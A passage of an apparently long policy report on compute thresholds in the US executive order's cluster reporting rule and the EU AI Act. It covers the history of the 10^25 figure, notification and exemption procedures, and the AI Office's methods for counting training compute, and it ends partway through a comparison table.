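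All three groups thought the bureau had underestimated the work and wanted less frequent reports. The Chamber pointed out that a company would need to involve the staff who forecast its customers' demand for computing. This is a fair objection to the cluster rule in particular, because owners had to report what they planned to acquire in the next six months. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) argued that reporting would cost very little compared with running such a cluster. That is clearly right at the bureau's estimate of about 330 hours a year per company, even if that estimate is ten times too low.

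None of the three business groups commented on the 300 Gbit/s figure or on precision. SIIA and CCIA asked for a consistent way to measure compute and recommended the principles of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Those principles are about the training compute of models, so adopting them would probably not have settled how to rate a cluster.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) recommended replacing compute thresholds with performance thresholds. That could work for models, which the government can test, but it makes little sense for clusters. A cluster with no model on it has no dangerous abilities to measure, and its speed mostly determines what someone could train on it.

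Others wanted the bureau to collect more. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, Chaudhry (2024) proposed a national registry of large groups of chips. Cloud companies would report the types and numbers of their chips, developers would report which hardware they had trained on, and chipmakers would report large sales. The government could then compare the three sets of reports. For the registry, he used the order's original definition, which required co-location and 100 Gbit/s networking, instead of the bureau's new one.

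### The line and the largest clusters

When Biden signed the order, few clusters, if any, were above the threshold. By March 2025, the largest known one, xAI's Colossus, had a peak speed of 2.0 × 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit precision, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). That is twice the threshold, and its peak speed in 8-bit precision is about four times the threshold. The speed of the leading cluster had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019, according to the same paper. At that rate, the leading cluster would have had a speed of about 5.5 × 10^19 operations per second in October 2023, a little over half of the threshold.

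Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic, part of Project Rainier, had about 700,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. Its capacity in FP8 would be about nine times the order's reporting threshold. At 40% utilisation, such a site could perform 10^26 operations in about three days. If the capacity of the largest cluster kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be roughly eight or nine times the threshold in FP16 by October 2026.

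The line covered at most 15 companies in the bureau's 2024 estimate, but by now it would cover many ordinary commercial sites unless Commerce raised it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold the equivalent of over 13 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, enough for about 260 clusters at the FP8 line. The actual number of clusters above the line is much lower, because many chips are in smaller groups and many others are in far larger ones.

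In July 2025, Trump used electric power to define the large data centres whose construction he wanted to speed up. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) describes federal support for those that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. A power threshold doesn't depend on numerical precision, but the computing speed it corresponds to changes as chips improve. On Epoch AI's figures for power per chip, reaching 10^20 operations per second in FP8 takes about 73 megawatts with H100s and about 42 with Blackwell chips. With each generation of chips, a fixed power threshold therefore allows more computing, and a fixed speed threshold covers smaller sites.

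### Clusters that serve models, and training over several sites

AI companies use their chips both to train models and to run finished models for customers, which is called serving or inference. The definition depends on what a cluster could do, so companies still had to report a cluster that only served models if its chips were capable of training. This is reasonable where the operator can move chips between the two jobs, but less useful where it can't. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic may have no operational control over the machines on which cloud companies sell access to their models, and so can't shift them to research. Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI's models may have used up to about a quarter as much computing power as OpenAI's own fleet. A register of clusters would have listed such machines without showing that the developer couldn't use them for training.

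The order counted each site separately, so a company could link three sites of 4 × 10^19 operations per second each, for a total of 1.2 × 10^20, without having to report any of them. If the company used them for a training run above 10^26 operations, the order's reporting duty for models would still have applied.

For foreign customers of American cloud companies, the interim rule covered a run above 10^26 operations only if it took place on a cluster that met the definition. If a foreign customer had split a run over three sites too small to meet the definition, it would not have triggered that report, however large the run.

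The bureau's revised definition would have closed the gap for owners, but it may have gone too far. Without the co-location test, "transitively connected" could join every site that a cloud company links by fast fibre into a single cluster. Oracle's planned system, which will connect its 800,000 chips across several data centres, would count as one cluster under the revision and as several under the order. The revision's reach depended on the phrase "data center networking", which the bureau kept in the regulation but dropped from its explanation. If the phrase means the network inside a data centre, distant sites would still have been separate clusters, and removing the co-location test would have changed very little.

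According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the order showed that governments can run compute-based reporting and that cloud companies can supply the reports, but nobody has tested the reports' accuracy against an owner who wants to hide something. The first part of that claim overstates what the order showed about clusters, because the bureau's January 2024 survey went to model developers, and cluster owners never had to file the quarterly reports the bureau proposed.

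## How the EU AI Act came to use 10^25

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no compute threshold and hardly dealt with models. It sorted AI systems by use and set strict rules for high-risk uses. A company that only supplied the model inside someone else's system would have had to do little more than cooperate with that system's maker (Kutterer, 2024, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*). The figure of 10^25 entered the text in December 2023, in the last days of the negotiations.

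### Two drafts, nine days apart

The AI Act needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. Each adopted its own version, and their negotiators then met with the Commission in meetings called trilogues. The Council settled its version on 6 December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT. It extended some of the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems, but a company could avoid them by banning high-risk uses in its terms. The Parliament's version of June 2023 went further and put duties on every developer of a "foundation model", then the usual term for a general-purpose AI model.

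Neither version singled out the most capable models. In the autumn of 2023, the negotiators took up the idea of stricter duties for "very capable" models, and they needed a way to decide which models those were. Compute came into the talks late, according to Kutterer, who credits the suggestion to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. The negotiators considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26.

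In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for models. Spain, which then chaired the Council, circulated a compromise on 28 November, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Spain described the new duties as "very limited" and let companies meet them by following codes of practice, probably to win over the three governments. In this draft, a model could enter the systemic-risk class through its capabilities or its reach in the EU market. The draft presumed sufficient capabilities above 10^26 operations, and sufficient reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access.

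The 10^26 figure very likely came from the US. President Biden had signed his order four weeks earlier, and the Spanish draft's definition of a floating-point operation repeats the order's wording, including its odd mention of an "assignment".

By 7 December, Spain's next text had lowered the threshold to 10^25, and the negotiators reached a political agreement the following day. Deutsch (2023) reported in *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT* that the deal would limit how the advanced ChatGPT model could operate, so at least some journalists understood from the start that it covered OpenAI's best model.

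### Documented reasons and later ones

None of the published texts explains why the threshold fell from 10^26 to 10^25 in nine days, but a comparison of the two drafts suggests a reason. Under the November draft, a model with 10,000 business users in the EU would have been classed as a systemic risk whatever its training compute, and GPT-4 probably had enough users to qualify. The December text made the number of business users only one factor for the Commission to weigh. Without the automatic test, a threshold of 10^26 would have covered no known model on the market, not even GPT-4.

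A threshold of 10^26 would also have conflicted with both drafts' definition of "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The presumption would have missed all of those models. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 solved both problems, but this explanation for the change is inferred from the drafts. The lower number could equally have been a concession to the Parliament, which had wanted duties for all foundation models.

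Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, one of the introductory paragraphs that give the reasons for the law, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" when the Act entered into force, and the threshold as "initial". This explains why the legislators used compute and expected to revise the number, but not why they chose 10^25 over, say, 3 × 10^25.

The European Commission gave a fuller account in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers that was online in March 2025. It said that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, that reaching it costs tens of millions of euros, and that "a handful of companies" develop such models. This account fits December 2023 well, but it was out of date by March 2025, because xAI had released Grok 3, which used an estimated 46 times as much training compute as the threshold.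 A threshold that far below the leading model also covers many models that are not among the most advanced.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give another argument for using compute, which is that it combines a model's size and its amount of training data in one number that is easy to estimate. The Commission made this argument for a different threshold, 10^23 operations, which it uses as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose. It derived that threshold from the Act's recitals, which treat a billion parameters as a sign of generality, and from the amount of compute developers typically use for models of that size. After a public consultation, it dropped some academic models from its examples as unrepresentative and changed the number. Nobody has published a comparable derivation for 10^25.

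At a press conference after the deal, the Commission said that lawmakers had not written the rules "with certain companies in mind", as Techzine reported. It also declined to name the models covered, saying the companies were best placed to assess that themselves. The first claim is hard to test, because someone would choose a number just below the estimate for GPT-4 whether they wanted to cover OpenAI in particular or whichever company was ahead.

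### What a run of 10^25 operations costs

Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $7 million is lower than the Commission's. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) reaches almost the same figure and shows each step. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that such laws regulate, but his arithmetic is easy to check.

Clark assumed Nvidia's H100 chips, FP8 precision, 40% utilisation and a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. At that precision, an H100 has a top speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, so at 40% utilisation it performs 8 × 10^14 per second, or 2.88 × 10^18 per hour. A run of 10^25 operations then takes about 3.47 million chip-hours and costs $6.94 million. Clark multiplied this by 1.5 to allow for bugs and cluster failures, which gives $10.4 million. With the same allowance, a run of 10^26 operations costs $104 million.

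Less favourable assumptions close most of the gap with the Commission's "tens of millions". If the developer trains in FP16 at only 20% utilisation, Clark's method gives about $28 million. His figure also leaves out salaries.

Clark estimated that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single run by March 2024, while many had spent more than $10 million. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. He gave the example of the French company Mistral, whose Mistral Large model he guessed was above the threshold. If he was right, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 brought in a company from one of the three countries that had opposed binding rules.

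The lowest threshold the negotiators considered was 10^21 operations. On the same assumptions, a training run of that size costs about $700, so that threshold would have put student projects in the strictest class.

Cost probably was not the reason for choosing 10^25, since the recital justifies the threshold by capability alone. The cost of reaching it also protects small developers less over time, because each generation of chips performs more operations per dollar while the threshold stays the same.

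### From the count to the notification

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The compute threshold applies only to the first condition, and the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets it.

Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's guidelines tell developers to estimate the cumulative total before pre-training starts. A company that plans a run of 2 × 10^25 operations therefore has to notify the Commission before it has trained anything. A company that plans 8 × 10^24 doesn't, but it has to keep track of its total. If it later decides to add 4 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning, bringing the total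 to 1.2 × 10^25, the two weeks start when it knows it will pass the threshold.

The AI Act generally does not apply to research and development before a product reaches the market. The Commission treats the notification requirement as an exception, because requiring notification only after release would defeat its purpose. The provider must report its compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how it made the estimate.

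The threshold also matters for open models. Developers who publish a model and its weights under a free licence are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements, unless the model is in the systemic-risk class.

### Contesting the presumption

When a provider notifies the Commission of a model, it may argue that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The provider has to supply the evidence, and the Commission will check whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

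The provider's most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider can submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if it hasn't trained the model yet. The Commission strongly advises adding technical details such as parameter count and training methods. It compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, because it does not regard high-impact capabilities as a fixed level. It also considers how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold.

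A provider whose model is just above the threshold therefore has a better case each year that the model is ordinary. In December 2023, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations had more than half the estimated compute of GPT-4, and its provider would have struggled to argue this. Grok 4 took about 40 times as much compute as that model. A provider with the same model today could make a strong case with a few benchmark scores, although better training methods can still make a smaller model one of the best.

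Safeguards are not grounds for an exemption. If a company trains its model to refuse questions about nerve agents and argues that the model is now safe, the Commission still considers the model to pose systemic risks, which the company must keep assessing and reducing. The company can cite the refusals to show how it meets that duty. This is sensible, because a company exempted for its safeguards would no longer have to check whether they work.

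A provider whose model is among the most advanced seems to have no other argument against classification. The Act defines systemic risks as risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and it defines those capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Kutterer criticised these definitions as circular and expected the ambiguity to lead more providers to contest their classification.

A provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. Before the Commission rejects them, the provider can read the draft decision and the file, and respond. If the Commission does reject them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, so a provider that ignored them while it waited has been in breach. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, but the provider must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change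 substantially.

Kutterer compares this procedure with those in two other EU laws. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that objects to its classification has to go to court. The AI Act instead follows the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies as "gatekeepers" and lets a company put its objections to the Commission first. Kutterer suggests that the legislators included the right to object because so little was known about the risks of these models.

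### Designation below the line

The Commission can also place a model in the systemic-risk class when its training compute is under 10^25. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists that advises the AI Office. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's parameters and training data, its performance in evaluations, its access to tools and its number of users. The annex keeps the November draft's figure of 10,000 business users as a sign of a large impact on the market.

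The Commission has said that a model behind the state of the art may still pose systemic risks through its reach or the software others build around it. Designation also matters for models that become highly capable with unusually little compute. An official quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons in 2025 cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a developer that had reached the frontier this way.

A designated provider takes on the extra duties when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months it can ask for a reassessment if new reasons have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission can also designate a model that passed 10^25 if its provider failed to notify the Commission. The duties then apply retroactively from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider risks a fine.

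The Commission has to find a model below 10^25 and justify designating it against the criteria, whereas the provider of a model above that threshold has to come forward itself and make any case against classification. A model below the threshold that the Commission has not examined stays outside the class by default, however capable it is.

### The power to change the number

Article 51 allows the Commission to amend the threshold, and to add benchmarks and other indicators, as technology changes. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which it adopts itself and which take effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Spain's November draft had instead provided for implementing acts, which give national governments more influence. In the same paper, Spain warned the other governments that they would have to give way to the Parliament on some of these powers, evidently including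 this one.

The Commission does not appear to have used the power. Its July 2025 guidelines noted that no delegated act had changed the threshold, and its published answers to common questions still gave 10^25 in April 2026. The legislators could also have changed the number in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. That regulation postponed many of the rules for high-risk uses, but a law-firm summary on Mondaq notes that it does not delay the duties for general-purpose models and lists no change to the compute threshold among the main amendments.

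If the aim is to catch dangerous abilities, improving algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because models can reach the same abilities with less compute. But the Act's class consists of the most advanced models, and the compute used to train those keeps growing, which is a reason to raise it. Some companies have asked for a higher threshold, saying that 10^25 now covers too wide a range of models. In 2023 the threshold was half the compute of the largest known training run. To return to that proportion, it would have to rise to about 2.5 × 10^26, which is higher than the threshold in the revoked US order.

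### How many models the line catches

In December 2023 the 10^25 threshold covered perhaps two known models, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted 33. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. Clark's prediction has therefore held up for the number of models, but the number of companies has probably grown more slowly, because each leading company has trained several.

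A more recent figure is less reliable. Tech Jacks Solutions attributed to Epoch AI a count of more than 30 models in May 2026, up from 12 less than two weeks earlier. That increase cannot be real growth, because Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 a year before. It more likely reflects a change in what was being counted.

The number of models the Act covers may differ from all of these. Epoch AI counts models worldwide using outside estimates, while the Act applies only to models on the EU market and relies on the provider's own figures. The Commission also treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, so three products built on the same run may appear as three entries in a database but need only one notification.

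The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. No provider is widely known to have contested its classification, so the standard of "manifestly" calling the presumption into question has not been publicly tested. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

### What changed on 2 August 2026

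The duties for general-purpose models, including the notification, have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for the first year. During that year the AI Office offered to work with companies, especially those that had signed the code of practice for general-purpose models, and promised to treat signatories who fell short as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

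The threshold stayed the same when enforcement began, but a company that undercounted its compute could now be fined for failing to notify. In the first year, a company that estimated 9 × 10^24 but used 1.1 × 10^25 had faced little risk of a penalty.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, explains that companies following an official European technical standard are presumed to comply. No such standard exists for general-purpose models, and the Commission has not yet asked for one. The code of practice helps a company show that it complies, but following it doesn't mean the company is presumed to comply.

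Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This later deadline covers GPT-4, the model that the negotiators most likely had in mind, and Grok 4, which had the largest known training run, since both came out before August 2025.

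## The AI Office's rules for counting

The AI Act gives little detail on which operations count towards its threshold of 10^25. Under Recital 111, the total covers the computation for everything a developer does to make the model more capable before deploying it. The recital gives fine-tuning, pre-training and the generation of synthetic data as examples. The detailed rules are in an annex to the guidelines that the European Commission issued on 18 July 2025. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, and its AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models.

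The July 2025 rules are probably still current, though the Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology makes it necessary. In May 2026 the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the July 2025 text. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from the end of July 2026, gives two later dates for the guidelines, 28 April and 18 July 2026, but mentions no change to the counting rules. The July date may be an error for 18 July 2025. The April date may belong to a list of questions and answers that the AI Office published in 2026, which CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* covers.

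### Counting from the hardware

A provider may use any method to estimate its training compute, and the European Commission describes two common ones. One starts from records of the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, and U the utilisation.

The annex contains worked examples for eight anonymous models. Model B is an image generator with a billion parameters, and its developer reported 200,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. Chip-hours combine N and L, so the Commission only had to convert them to seconds: 200,000 × 3,600 = 7.2 × 10^8. It assumed a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and a utilisation of 50%, which gives 7.2 × 10^8 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5, or about 1.1 × 10^23. The Commission rounds this to 10^23.

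The utilisation in this example is a guess. The AI Office's April 2025 consultation draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, lists the training compute of what is evidently the same model as 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, because the AI Office then assumed 56% utilisation.

If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results. Suppose a company trains on 10,000 H100s for 30 days and then on 20,000 for another 30 days, with the chips running at 35% of their peak FP16 speed throughout. The first period adds 9.0 × 10^24 operations and the second adds 1.8 × 10^25, for a total of 2.7 × 10^25. If a provider mixes types of chip, it uses their average peak speed, weighted by the number of each type.

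H, the chip's peak speed, depends on the number format used in training. An H100's peak speed is twice as high in FP8 as in FP16, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number of bits. In its draft, the AI Office told providers to average H over number formats as well as chip types. The Commission left that instruction out of the final text, but a company that trains partly in FP8 still has to average this way to get the right count. The examples in the annex use FP16 speeds.

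Utilisation is also easy to get wrong. The formula needs a chip's average speed as a share of its peak speed, but monitoring software often reports the share of time the chip is active, which can be close to 100% while the chip runs at 40% of its peak speed. The Commission calls U the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" and does not say which measure it means. A provider that used the share of time could overstate its compute by a factor of two or three.

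### Counting from the model's design

The other method needs no information about the chips. The provider multiplies the number of operations for one full pass (forward and backward) by the number of passes. For large language models of the usual type, called transformers, the European Commission accepts a shortcut:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The Commission does not derive the factor of 6 but refers readers to Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling laws for neural language models* (2020).

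A model consists mostly of grids of parameters. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter for each token. In the backward pass, it uses each parameter again to work out how much each input contributed to the error, so that it can pass the error back to the previous layer. This takes another two operations. It also works out how to adjust the parameter by multiplying the error by the input and adding the result to a running total, which takes two more. The backward pass therefore takes four, and the two passes together take six operations per parameter for each token.

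A grid with three inputs and two outputs has six parameters. The forward pass takes six multiplications and six additions. Passing the error back takes another 12 operations, and working out the adjustments takes 12 more. The total is 36 operations, or six for each parameter.

Model A in the annex is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 operations. D, the number of training tokens, includes repeats, so it is about 10 trillion for Model G, whose developer went through 61 billion tokens of data 164 times.

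The formula leaves out the operations a transformer uses to compare each token with the tokens before it. These comparisons use no parameters of their own, but they take more operations as the text gets longer. The Commission therefore limits the formula to "large" models, which a footnote defines as those with many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. This test excludes almost no models, because a few hundred thousand parameters would be enough for an input of a million tokens, and general-purpose models have billions.

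The footnote probably contains a mistake. In a standard transformer, the comparisons add a fraction of about T/(12d) to the formula's result, where T is the length of the text in tokens and d is the model's width, or how many numbers it uses to represent each token. The comparisons are therefore negligible when the width is much larger than a twelfth of the text's length, but the footnote uses the number of parameters instead of the width. For a model with a width of 4,096 that trains on passages of 8,192 tokens, the comparisons add about 17%. With passages of 128,000 tokens, they would take more than twice as many operations as the formula counts, unless the model's design limits them. A provider that trained on long passages could meet the footnote's condition and still report a figure that is far too low.

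The Commission also limits the shortcut to "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so their compute has to be counted differently.

In the draft, the AI Office tried both methods on one model, with 1.1 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens. The design gave 2.0 × 10^22 operations and the hardware records gave 2.1 × 10^22. This agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks, because engineers usually calculate utilisation by dividing the number of operations the model needs by the number the chips could have done. If the model's documentation got its 56% utilisation figure that way, the hardware result already depended on the design result.

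### What goes into the total

The European Commission decided it could not write a complete list of what counts, because training methods change too quickly. Its general rule for the 10^25 threshold is that providers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It gives examples of what to include and what to leave out.

| Activity | Does it count toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
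| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including data the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into the new model or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
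| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Training the larger "parent" model in distillation, where a model learns from another model's outputs | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The rule on synthetic data can add a lot to the count. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for generating all 100, because it could not have picked the best 10 without the others. Generating text uses only forward passes, which take about two operations per parameter per token.

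As a larger example, suppose a developer uses a model with 400 billion parameters to generate ten trillion tokens and keeps the best trillion. Generating the tokens takes 2 × 4 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 operations. Training a new model with 100 billion parameters on the trillion kept tokens takes 6 × 10^23. The generation takes about 13 times as much compute as the training, and the total of 8.6 × 10^24 is not far below the systemic-risk threshold.

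If the developer put all the generated text online, its count would fall to 6 × 10^23. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from the rest of the internet. This is a good reason for developers that collected the data from the web. It doesn't apply to the developer that generated the data, but the exclusion covers that developer too. Few companies would give such data to their competitors just to lower their count, but a company that wanted to publish it anyway would also get a lower count.

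The exclusion of failed experiments fits poorly with the rule on discarded samples. A company that generates a trillion tokens and trains on 1% of them has to count the compute used to generate all of them, but if the data turns out to be useless and the company discards it all, it counts none of that compute. This follows from the general rule, since data that nobody used can't have improved the model, but it means that keeping a small share of the data can change the total greatly.

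The Commission excludes from the count research that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". The exclusion applies when a team tries twenty training methods on small models and uses the best one for the large model. It is less clear whether it applies when a program runs the trials and picks the best method itself. The AI Office's draft avoided this problem by excluding all research, test runs and tuning of settings before the large pre-training run, whether people or software learned from them.

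Excluding evaluations and red-teaming is sensible because a company close to the threshold would otherwise have a reason to test its model less. The exclusion covers only purely diagnostic work, so if a company turns the transcripts of its red-team tests into private training data, the compute used to generate them presumably counts.

The exclusion of auxiliary models matters most for reinforcement learning. A reward model scores another model's answers, and a value function predicts how well an unfinished answer will turn out. The compute used to train either one doesn't count. The Commission doesn't mention the compute used to run them during training, but it may count under the general rule, since the scores determine how the main model's parameters change. The main model also writes many answers before the developer can update its parameters. The Commission doesn't mention reinforcement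 learning by name in the annex, but the compute used to generate these answers almost certainly counts, because they are private data that a model generated.

The AI Office's rules exclude repeated calculations. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, which take up a lot of memory, so developers often delete some of them and calculate them again later. If a developer did this for the whole model, the chips would perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The design formula already leaves out the extra two, but a provider that counts from hardware has to subtract them.

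Outsiders may not learn how the AI Office resolves these doubtful cases. According to CADE, the office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers only when those discussions fail.

### A narrower count and the 10^23 line

The European Commission gives "training compute" two meanings. To find out whether a model has systemic risk, a provider uses the cumulative count described above. For a model without systemic risk, the provider counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters.

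The narrower count applies to the threshold for classing a model as general-purpose. Providers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text. Suppose a small company uses 5 × 10^22 operations to generate private synthetic data and 7 × 10^22 to train a model on it. Its cumulative total is 1.2 × 10^23, but the narrower count leaves out the operations used to generate the data, so the model is probably not general-purpose under the guidelines. The Commission does not explain why it uses a narrower count here, but it wanted a test that small companies could easily apply, so it probably meant to spare them the extra bookkeeping.

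The Commission derived the 10^23 figure from Recital 98 of the Act, which mentions a billion parameters and training on "a large amount of data" but does not define that amount. Under the 6PD formula, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 after training on about 17 trillion tokens, so that is roughly what the Commission means by a large amount.

In its draft, the AI Office had proposed a threshold of 10^22, which corresponds to about 1.7 trillion tokens. It based this on four models with training compute of 3 × 10^21, 2 × 10^22, 7.5 × 10^22 and 1.2 × 10^23. These figures cover a 40-fold range, and three of the four are above the proposed threshold.

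Hundreds of stakeholders contributed to the consultation, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Afterwards, the Commission dropped the models that universities and research non-profits had trained purely for research. The final annex omits the two smallest models and adds six others. Its eight models range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, with a median of about 1.6 × 10^23. Only Model A is clearly below the new threshold.

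The number therefore depended heavily on whose models the Commission considered typical. Its reason for leaving out the academic ones is fair, since the AI Act regulates products on the market. But the higher threshold also exempts commercial models between 10^22 and 10^23. Model A, for example, would not count as general-purpose, although the Commission used it to help set the threshold. It has nearly four times the one billion parameters mentioned in the recital, its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens, and the Commission still considers it a useful reference for models of this kind.

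The 10^23 line is less strict than the 10^25 presumption because a model above it does not count as general-purpose if it can do only a narrow range of tasks. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that only transcribes speech. Models that only play chess or forecast the weather also fall outside the definition, whatever their compute. A model below the line can still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The Commission's short summary leaves out these exceptions, which makes the line look like a firm rule.

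The Commission chose 10^23 because models typically used that much training compute when it set the threshold. If developers keep training small models on more data, the same method would give a higher threshold in a few years. Mayer Brown still described 10^23 as the current threshold in July 2026.

### The 30% error margin

A provider has to report an estimate that, in its best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and document its assumptions and uncertainties. The European Commission allows this margin because precise figures are hard to get, especially before training is complete. The AI Office's draft proposed a tighter limit, accepting approximations that changed the result by less than 5%.

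Because the 10^25 threshold is exact, an estimate within the permitted margin of error may not settle whether a model is above it. If a provider reports 7.7 × 10^24, the true total may be up to 1.3 times as high, or about 10^25. If it reports 1.4 × 10^25, the true total may be as low as 9.8 × 10^24. Two companies could train identical models and make honest estimates on opposite sides of the threshold, in which case only one of them would notify the Commission.

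Utilisation alone can produce this result. Suppose a company's chips could have performed 2.6 × 10^25 operations at peak speed. If the company estimates average utilisation at 40%, it gets 1.04 × 10^25 operations, which is above the 10^25 threshold. An estimate of 31% gives 8.1 × 10^24, which is below the threshold but within 30% of the first figure. The company has to use its best judgement, so it may not choose the lower figure just because it is convenient, but an outsider would find it hard to prove that it had done so.

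The annex has no instruction for a provider whose estimate is below 10^25 but whose margin extends above it. The Act refers to the actual amount of computation, so an acceptable estimate may not protect a provider whose true total exceeds 10^25. The safe course is to contact the AI Office when an estimate reaches about 7.7 × 10^24.

The margin applies to the overall total, so a provider's estimate for a small part of it can be much further off. If synthetic data accounts for 10% of a model's reported compute and that figure is a third of the true amount, the true total is 20% higher than reported. This helps companies that buy synthetic data and don't know how many samples the seller threw away.

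The 30% margin makes no difference for most of the largest models. Grok 4's estimated total, for example, is 50 times the threshold. The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, so 30% equals about ten weeks of growth. The margin matters for companies well behind the leaders, which also have the best case for an exemption.

### The industry's standard and other ways to count

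Before the AI Office wrote its rules, the main public guidance on counting came from industry. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute aims to let developers apply compute thresholds consistently and objectively. The Forum would prefer thresholds based on what models can do, but it accepts compute as a useful substitute until capability tests improve. It suggests that compute could be one of several triggers for testing a model directly. The Commission similarly calls compute an imperfect proxy, and it may use benchmarks in future to decide which models are general-purpose.

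Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that no standard method existed and recommended the Forum's guidance. They wanted developers to calculate compute from the model's design and the amount of training data. With a single method, two companies with the same model would get the same number, which the Commission's free choice of method does not ensure. The Commission's approach is easier for a company that has good records of its chips but uses an unusual design for which no simple formula exists, though this flexibility comes with the wide error margin.

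Large AI companies run the Forum, and the thresholds are meant to regulate them. They know best how to measure their own training runs, but they would also benefit from a narrow count. The two trade groups that asked the US Commerce Department to adopt the Forum's principles had a similar interest. A regulator can reasonably use the Forum's arithmetic, but it should decide for itself which activities to include, because that depends on the purpose of the law.

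Which activities are counted can matter more than the arithmetic. For example, a hypothetical model might use 7 × 10^24 operations for pre-training, 2 × 10^24 for updating its parameters during post-training, 2 × 10^24 for generating private synthetic data and 1 × 10^24 for evaluations.

| Way of counting | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, as Heim and Koessler recommend | 7 × 10^24 | No |
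| The Commission's narrower count | 9 × 10^24 | No |
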